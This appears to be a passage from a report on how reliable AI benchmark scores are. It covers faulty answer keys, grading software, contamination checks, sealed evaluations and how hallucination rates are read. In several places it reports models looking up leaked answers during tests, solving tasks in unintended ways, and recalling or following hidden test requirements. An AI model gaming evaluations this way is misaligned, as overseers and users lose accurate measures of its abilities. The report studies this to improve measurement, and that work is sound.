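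A much larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), rechecked all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each item, with eight samples, to show where they consistently disagreed with the key. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and passed an item only if both the question and the answer looked sound. Two teams independently repaired the items that seemed fixable, and a final reviewer chose between the repairs or combined them without changing what the question was meant to test.

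Zhai and colleagues found 668 items sound as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle 689. One repaired question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another determines how much of it to accept. The question asked what share would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer key gave a share below 1, on the grounds that the two jobs can use different computing routines, which produce slightly different numbers. In theory, the share is exactly 1.

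There were fewer wrong keys than the 1,143 repairs, because some repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the text-only items whose question or answer had changed, and 10.0 points on the text-only exam as a whole. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items must make up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation gives about 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

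The corrections raised the models' scores by about 8 to 12 points but did not reverse the order of any two models. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, moving from 40.4% to 48.2%, and Grok 4.1 stayed last, moving from 19.9% to 29.0%. The ceiling formula predicts this when wrong keys penalise every model about equally. The faulty items had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because a confident right answer is marked as a confident error when the key is wrong. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the changed items.

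The new scores also need some caution. The auditors used model answers as evidence, so some repairs may be biased towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions. The full set also still includes the 689 unsettled items, and nobody knows how many of them have wrong keys.

### Audits that check only failures

Ansari and colleagues, most of them physicists at Yale University, report far larger corrections. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the auditors rechecked only questions that this model had failed on every attempt, and they dropped the faulty ones instead of repairing them, which left 116 of 202. Dropping 86 failed questions would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82% without any regrading. That is fair if all 86 were faulty, but faulty questions that the model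 passed stayed in the test, so the corrected score is probably too high.

The auditors' results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in the theory of solids and liquids, are stronger evidence. They repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the same model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method.

Among the benchmarks written by experts, the largest jump came on CritPt, a set of research-style physics problems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers, so they derived their own for 56 of the problems. The model scored 82.6% on these before any repairs to the questions. The 14 omitted problems can explain only part of the difference, because even if the model had failed all of them, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the reported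 figure. The rest must come from the grading or the official answers, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing those answers.

PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks, includes a question about the tension in a rope tied around three balls. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal to the key's √6P/18. PHYBench's grading software compares the form of the two expressions, so it gave the model no credit. Across PHYBench and two other benchmarks with questions from public sources, the auditors traced 148 of 152 failures to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model.

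### Faulty tests of computer code

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model by running its code against a set of tests instead of comparing its answer with a key. The model passes a task if its code passes every test. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, and three engineers reviewed each one before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

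The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asked for a feature that reads type annotations in code, but its tests required a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the instructions left out. One of these tasks came from a software update that fixed three bugs, but its instructions described only the third.

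The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, where faults are likely to be concentrated. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models could never pass these, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only about 3 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, which would put the highest possible score between 90% and 95%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of these faults and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

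OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the share at 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

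Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tests are too lenient. The engineers judged that on 9.4% of the tasks, the tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also pass broken tasks by guessing unstated requirements. A benchmark can therefore fail good code and pass bad code, and these errors partly cancel in the score. False passes are more worrying for people who use the code, and an audit of failures alone will miss them.

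Benchmarks of unpublished problems written by specialists have also contained errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together about 42% of the original 350.

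### Answers that the software never reads

A model can also answer a sound question correctly and still be marked wrong because of the software that runs the test. That software collects the reply, finds the answer in it and compares that answer with the key. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited each of these steps in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, using 48,662 questions and ten models. Where they could, they kept the model's replies fixed and changed only the rule for reading or scoring them, so any change in the score came from the rule.

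Auditors found 15 recurring kinds of fault in benchmarks. The software for one benchmark, RedSage-Bench, cut off every reply at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software recorded blank replies. Letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

Changing the rule that finds the answer in a reply moved one score by 79.7 points, but effects this large are rare, and the median change among the affected models was 1.3 points. Smaller changes can still reorder a leaderboard. When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with the same settings wherever possible, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one of them. A score far below those of similar models is therefore a reason to read the raw replies before concluding that the model is weak.

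Berriche and colleagues also checked 998 answer keys that most of the models disagreed with. An automated checker with web search found 238 of them (23.8%) wrong and confirmed 653 as right. Such disagreement is a good way to find keys worth checking, but replacing all of these keys with the majority answer would have added more errors than it removed.

### Errors that remain on cleaned, easy tests

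*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces answer-key errors from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into later benchmarks that reused its questions, sometimes in many variants. Leading models had levelled off at about 95% on GSM8K, and many researchers assumed that bad questions accounted for most of the remaining 5%. To check this, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). They call the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a reliable model should be able to score 100% on them.

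Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K question, for example, described ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. The method misses any bad question on which all the models agree with the key, so its counts are minimums. They put the share of faulty GSM8K questions at 5%, though their table lists 26 removals from a sample of 300, nearly 9%.

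The share of apparent failures that were spurious varied widely between benchmarks. Here is the average number of errors per model before and after cleaning for four of them.

| Benchmark | Task | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | Questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| SVAMP | Simple word problems | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
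| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

About half of the models' errors on GSM8K were real, as were nearly all of their errors on the pronoun questions. In one pronoun question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it" got full of ink, and the models had to identify what "it" was. Most of them answered the pen instead of the coffee.

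The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting had the lowest average error rate across the text benchmarks, at 0.75%, and Mistral Small had the highest, at 11.1%. On the cleaned GSM8K questions, o1 made two errors in 274, or 0.7%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.6%.

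Some of the remaining errors also followed patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up even when a division had no remainder. Told that 4,422 pupils were going on a trip in buses with 6 seats each, it correctly calculated 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. The problem was hard to see from its score on the cleaned GSM8K, where it got only 5 of 274 questions wrong.

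## Experiments that check whether models have seen the test

Wrong answer keys lower a model's score, while contamination raises it. Contamination happens when a model gets test items or their answers from its training data or by searching during the test. Inferring a failure rate from a score requires knowing how much of the score came from contamination. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers have developed several ways to check for contamination without it.

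### How a test reaches a model

The simplest way for a model to see a test is through a word-for-word copy in its training data. Benchmarks are often public, and people soon copy them into forums, code repositories and other datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes. A developer who excludes the original file may still collect one of these copies. Training data can also contain close variants, such as a translation or the same problem with different names, and a model can learn the answer from these even though the text doesn't match the test.

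*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leaked test items from tuning towards a benchmark, where a developer trains a model on similar questions or on the expected answer format, but not on the test items. Like leaked items, such tuning can raise a score by more than the model's ability has improved, but it isn't contamination. A model with web search can also look up the answers during the test.

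In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure by controlling which items each model saw. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. Only a private record showed which answer was correct, so a model that hadn't seen the record could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each of two models, one on the records for half of the tasks and the other on the records for the rest. For each task, one version of each model had seen the record and the other hadn't, so differences in difficulty between seen and unseen tasks can't explain a gap in scores between the two.

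Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gains were still 2.8 to 10.3 points after Singh reworded or restructured the tasks, so rewording a leaked question doesn't make it safe to use. But these figures can't serve as a standard correction for other benchmarks, because Singh repeated each record 32 times in training and used tasks that no model, however skilled, could solve without having seen the record. On an ordinary benchmark, a model can answer some questions correctly without having seen them, and exposure doesn't raise its score on those.

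### Searching the training data

The oldest check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test, then compare the model's scores on items with and without a match. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The search flagged more than half the items on a quarter of their benchmarks, but removing them barely changed most scores.

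Searching a model's training data for text from the test can turn up harmless matches, for instance when the data includes a news article that a question quotes but not the answer. The search also misses paraphrases and translations. For most commercial models, only the developer has the training data needed to run it.

### Writing a twin of the test

Outsiders can instead write a new test that closely resembles the old one and give both to the same model. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), writing a set of 1,205 new problems called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops.

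A drop like this is evidence of contamination only if the new test is no harder than the old one. In the GSM1k study, people solved about four problems in fifteen minutes from either set, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the 8-point drops.

Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and a matching test may not reveal that the developer tuned the model for this style of problem. Training on thousands of GSM8K-style problems will raise the score on both tests, so the gap between them will stay small.

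### Changing names, numbers and conditions

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. Several smaller models scored at least a few points lower on the altered versions, while GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean a model had memorised the originals.

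Other studies change what a question asks. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed a condition in simple, familiar problems so that the usual answer no longer applied, and some models' performance fell by more than 50%. The altered problems resemble trick questions, so careless reading may explain part of the drop. Users can run into the same failure when their request looks like a well-known problem but differs in one detail.

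Recent coding models also do worse on altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment called MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops may come from overfitting to the original tasks, but an added requirement also gives a model one more way to fail. The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate these two effects.

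### When a lower score means a harder test

Another check compares a model's scores on items written before and after its training ended. The model can't have trained on the newer items, so a lower score on them may be a sign of contamination. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after the model's release. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because the newer tasks come from a different benchmark and may be harder.

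A control group can settle the matter. It consists of people or models that have seen neither set of items, such as a model whose training ended before the older set came out. Their drop from the old items to the new ones measures the change in difficulty, which leaves

effect of exposure = drop of the suspected model − drop of the control group

Suppose the suspected model falls from 90% to 78% and the control group from 80% to 72%. Eight of the model's twelve lost points then come from harder items, and about four from exposure. The control group's scores should be similar to the model's, because the same increase in difficulty lowers scores less near the top or bottom of a scale.

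Chen and colleagues avoided the difficulty problem another way, by disguising the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The software still behaved the same way and had the same bug. All four models solved fewer of the tasks when they were disguised, and took more actions, such as opening or searching a file.

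| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Drop, points | Actions per task, original | Actions per task, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11 | 20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51 | 92 |

The Gemini model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its drop may overstate the effect on the full benchmark.

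Chen and colleagues applied the disguise to the 110 newer tasks to check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them with or without it, as expected if the drops in the table came from lost familiarity. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had removed about a quarter of the successes, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance variation could hide a difference that small. A control with more tasks and models would be much stronger.

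The disguise also removes useful knowledge. Models learn the names and layout of popular projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, and this helps programmers who use the models to work on Django. In one Django task, the model reached the same fix in 37 actions on the original code and 217 on the disguised version. The drops in the table therefore reflect the loss of both memory of the benchmark and ordinary familiarity with the software.

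### Asking for details that only memory could supply

A more direct check is whether a model can supply details of the test that are not in its prompt. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, which contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, the question was probably in its training data. A model could produce a phrase that short by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce a whole page that way.

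*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applied this idea to four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out both the question and the reference answer word for word, ignoring spacing and capital letters. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in one problem. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K.

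The researchers then marked every leaked item wrong and recalculated the scores. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. These drops are the most that the detected leaks could have added to the scores, because the adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't seen it. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7%, for example, is almost useless as a measure of how well it can program. Leaks that the method missed would add to the total effect.

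OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the instructions didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task over 15 turns, while another model rated how much new detail their answers revealed. GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced the fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another task, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and fix from its ID alone.

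OpenAI published these cases as examples, without saying how common they were. Chen and colleagues estimated a rate by having experts show the model each task's description piece by piece and check its replies for details they hadn't yet shown it. Every model they tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of tasks, and reproduced parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure appears to include tasks where a model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from familiarity with the project.

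In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested how much models already knew about the benchmark. They gave models a bug report and the name of the project, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but no more than 53% on popular projects outside the benchmark, such as NumPy and PyTorch. Models have probably seen plenty of code from both groups, so general familiarity doesn't easily explain the gap. Some of the gap could still come from difficulty, since larger projects have more files to choose from.

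Models can also recall how a test will grade them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned requirements from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so on one. When asked to list its instructions for a music task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. That case is weak evidence, because textbooks give standard vocal ranges. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in earlier work. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

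A model that can't recite a test may still have trained on it. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having a model predict the next word of a text, with and without similar documents in its prompt. The extra documents tend to help with unfamiliar text and interfere with memorised text. On 11 open models whose training data is known, a dataset the model had trained on got a higher contamination score than one it hadn't about 95% of the time.

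The method didn't work on five newer models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The two Claude models usually replied as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text, and the scores of the other three didn't clearly separate likely training data from new text. Lau and colleagues point out that strong models already predict most words correctly, so the extra documents can change few predictions. A negative result from this kind of check is therefore weak evidence that the best commercial models haven't seen a test.

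### Finding the answer during the test

Contamination during a test is easier to study because researchers can block a website and rerun the same questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity. The agents found a copy of the question and its answer on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions from three benchmarks by about 15%.

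If that figure applies to Humanity's Last Exam, the copies added at most about half a point to the overall score. Web search as a whole roughly tripled one agent's score. Other websites may also contain answers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages published before the exam, scores fell further, but the date limit also excluded newer pages that were legitimately useful.

Estimates that compare different questions are less reliable. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a search agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent found answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all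 149 questions and 20.8% on those where the search returned no suspicious links, a difference that matches the estimate.

That comparison is valid only if the two groups of questions are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the same calculation would mean contamination lowered the score, since the agent got 87.3% on the full set and 90.2% on questions without suspicious links. The groups probably differ in difficulty, so the 4% estimate deserves little weight. Re-running the same questions with the source blocked, as Han and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

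Anthropic used the same approach for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. It flagged 11 problems that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and reran the problems. The agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But blocking websites does not affect what a model learned in training. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp with no search at all. Some of those answers may have come from leaked items, and others from ordinary knowledge.

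### Sealed tests

Private test questions stay off the web, but the model's developer may still see them. To test a commercial model, outsiders usually have to send their questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to keep them. The company could instead give the testers the model, but it has good commercial reasons to refuse.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a way to test a model without showing Google the questions or showing the testers the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how the model and the questions both go into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even its operator can't read. Cryptographic checks confirm that both stay private, so neither side has to trust the other.

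The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the pilot. AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one test with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried the idea in 2024, but only with the old model GPT-2 and public questions. Google's announcement gives no scores, so it shows that the procedure works but not how much difference it makes.

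Sealing a test keeps the developer from learning the questions when the test is run. It doesn't help if the questions came from public sources that the model has already seen, and it doesn't stop a developer from tuning a model to a known format. It also makes errors in the answer key harder for outsiders to find. The finding that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones is too tentative to count against sealing.

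### How much of the rise in scores comes from leakage

Some researchers think leakage explains much of the progress on public benchmarks. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* argues that contamination is widespread and growing, and cites an estimate that it reaches 91.8% in some cases. But a model can have seen many of a benchmark's items without this raising its score much, as the GPT-3 comparison showed.

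The controlled experiments suggest a smaller effect for leading models. The best models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. On the disguised software tasks, models kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores, even though the disguise also removed legitimate familiarity. Scores have also risen quickly where there is less sign of leakage. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An earlier OpenAI probe had found fewer and milder leaks in that benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified. Models may have seen more of SWE-Bench Pro since that probe, and many of its tasks are faulty, but the 57-point rise is far larger than the 6 to 14 points that the disguise removed.

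Leakage therefore probably explains only a modest part of the long-term rise in leading models' scores. It matters more for rankings, because a few leaked items can decide the order when one to four points separate the top five models. It can also account for much of an individual model's score, as ERNIE's results suggest.

### Clean scores and everyday use

If a model passes several of these checks, its benchmark score is more likely to reflect how well it would answer similar new questions. How often it fails in everyday use still depends on what people ask.

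Memorisation can be useful in everyday use. It helps a model answer the many questions that have well-known answers, and it helps programmers who work on Django. But a model has probably never seen the files or function names in a company's private code, so for programmers working on that code, results on disguised tasks are likely to be a better guide than the original scores. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's success rate was only 6 points lower on the disguised tasks, but it needed more than twice as many actions and 3.5 times as much input text, so the work would also be slower and more expensive.

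## Harder exams and tests taken from real work

When the top models get similar scores on a benchmark, designers usually respond with a harder one. Some write exams that test the limits of expert knowledge or invent puzzles that no model has seen. Others build tests from work that clients or employers have paid for. Either kind of test can separate the leading models again for a while, but neither samples what people ordinarily ask chatbots.

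### How designers make questions hard

Humanity's Last Exam is hard because specialists wrote its questions and a filter kept only those that leading models had failed. Each question has a short answer that software can check but a quick web search won't find. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes one question that asks for a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and another that asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

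The filter guarantees low scores at first, and some of the early improvement is luck. Suppose a model would answer a certain question correctly one time in five. It has an 80% chance of failing when the organisers try the question out, so the question will probably get into the exam. The model still has a 20% chance of answering it correctly at launch, and a launch score of a few percent can come from this luck alone. The filter also selects for the weaknesses of one generation of models, so a later model with different weaknesses will improve quickly on the exam, even if questions chosen another way would show a smaller improvement.

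FrontierMath relies on original problems that mathematicians write and keep unpublished. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can verify and a model is unlikely to guess. Tier 4, the hardest part, launched with about 50 research-level problems.

ARC-AGI, by contrast, requires almost no specialist knowledge. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version of the benchmark as a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve all of them. ARC-AGI-3 was therefore hard for models but, unlike the other two exams, within reach of ordinary people.

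All of these tests become saturated, so their designers keep updating them. Artificial Analysis now runs HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and a revised version of the physics benchmark CritPt. Epoch AI has added FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians had not answered. Each update leaves room for higher scores, but it also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

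### Eighteen months, fourteen months and six months

Models have improved very quickly on all three exams. Here are the best scores at launch and the latest ones for each.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Latest best score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% (o1, January 2025) | 55.5% (Claude Fable 5, summer 2026) | about 18 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 |
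| ARC-AGI-3 | below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 6 |

The first row combines results from different testers. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives the launch score and a record of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. Artificial Analysis later measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 on the exam by Phan and colleagues. Artificial Analysis has since moved to HLE-Diamond, where Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so 55.5% understates what the best models of late 2026 could score on the full exam.

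Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 40 points in the first 13 months and by 7 in roughly the next five. Wrong answer keys may account for some of the slowdown. Even if only 18% of the keys are wrong, as the organisers estimate, a faultless model would score about 82%. But Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with that many wrong keys unless the experts' questions had fewer errors than the rest.

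Latent Space reports the FrontierMath score as 97.6%, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98% and calls Tier 4 saturated. This score came from a corrected set of problems, whereas the launch score came from the original set. Epoch AI's review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, so some right answers probably counted as wrong in 2025. But the correction could explain only a small part of the rise. If a third of the Tier 4 reference answers had been wrong, a launch score of 5% would have corresponded to about 7.5% on the sound problems.

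The 97.6% score shows that GPT-6 Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems that have a definite answer. It probably handles easier mathematics well too, but the score is based on a few dozen research problems and doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes in household budgets or spreadsheet formulas.

### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for the purpose. ARC Prize tested the model in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, roughly how much work the model does before it acts.

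| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, the choice of harness changes the score by 80 points, far more than the gap between rival models on most leaderboards. ARC Prize considers the standard harness fairer for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The provider adapter is probably closer to what people get in OpenAI's own products. A business that connects the model to its own software could get either setup, depending on how its programmers handle the model's memory.

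OpenAI's announcement uses the 99.9% score, with a disclaimer, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort". The best of several runs tends to reflect good luck as well as ability. In the provider adapter column, the runs range from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the highest score didn't come from the highest effort. The shortfall from a perfect score is 0.1 points in the best run and 1.4 points at maximum effort, fourteen times as much. The average of the runs is a better guide to how often a model falls short. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers interviewed by Fortune, suspect that rerunning tests under different conditions is partly marketing, and say the model's safety report doesn't always explain how OpenAI ran them.

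GPT-6 Astra's result is still impressive in either harness. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a dispute between neighbours doesn't have a goal that software can check.

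### What a 59% hallucination rate means

Unlike most benchmarks, the knowledge test AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Under the rules Artificial Analysis (2025) published at launch, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

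Only four of the first 40 models tested on AA-Omniscience scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. About a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the newer version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The improvement is probably larger than the 54-point difference, because the newer version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

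The test also produces a figure called the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Right answers don't appear in it at all. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. This doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. To get the share of all questions it answers wrongly, multiply by the share it didn't get right:

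share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2's 79%, so it misses at least 21% of the questions. Since 59% of 21% is about 12%, it answers at least 12% of all the questions wrongly. That share would be about 15% if its accuracy were 75%, and about 18% if it were 70%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has published scores of 79% correct and 67 net, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. When either model doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a rate of 4%, so it can't have answered more than 4% of all the questions wrongly. Leading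 models therefore differ at least threefold in how often they give false answers on this test.

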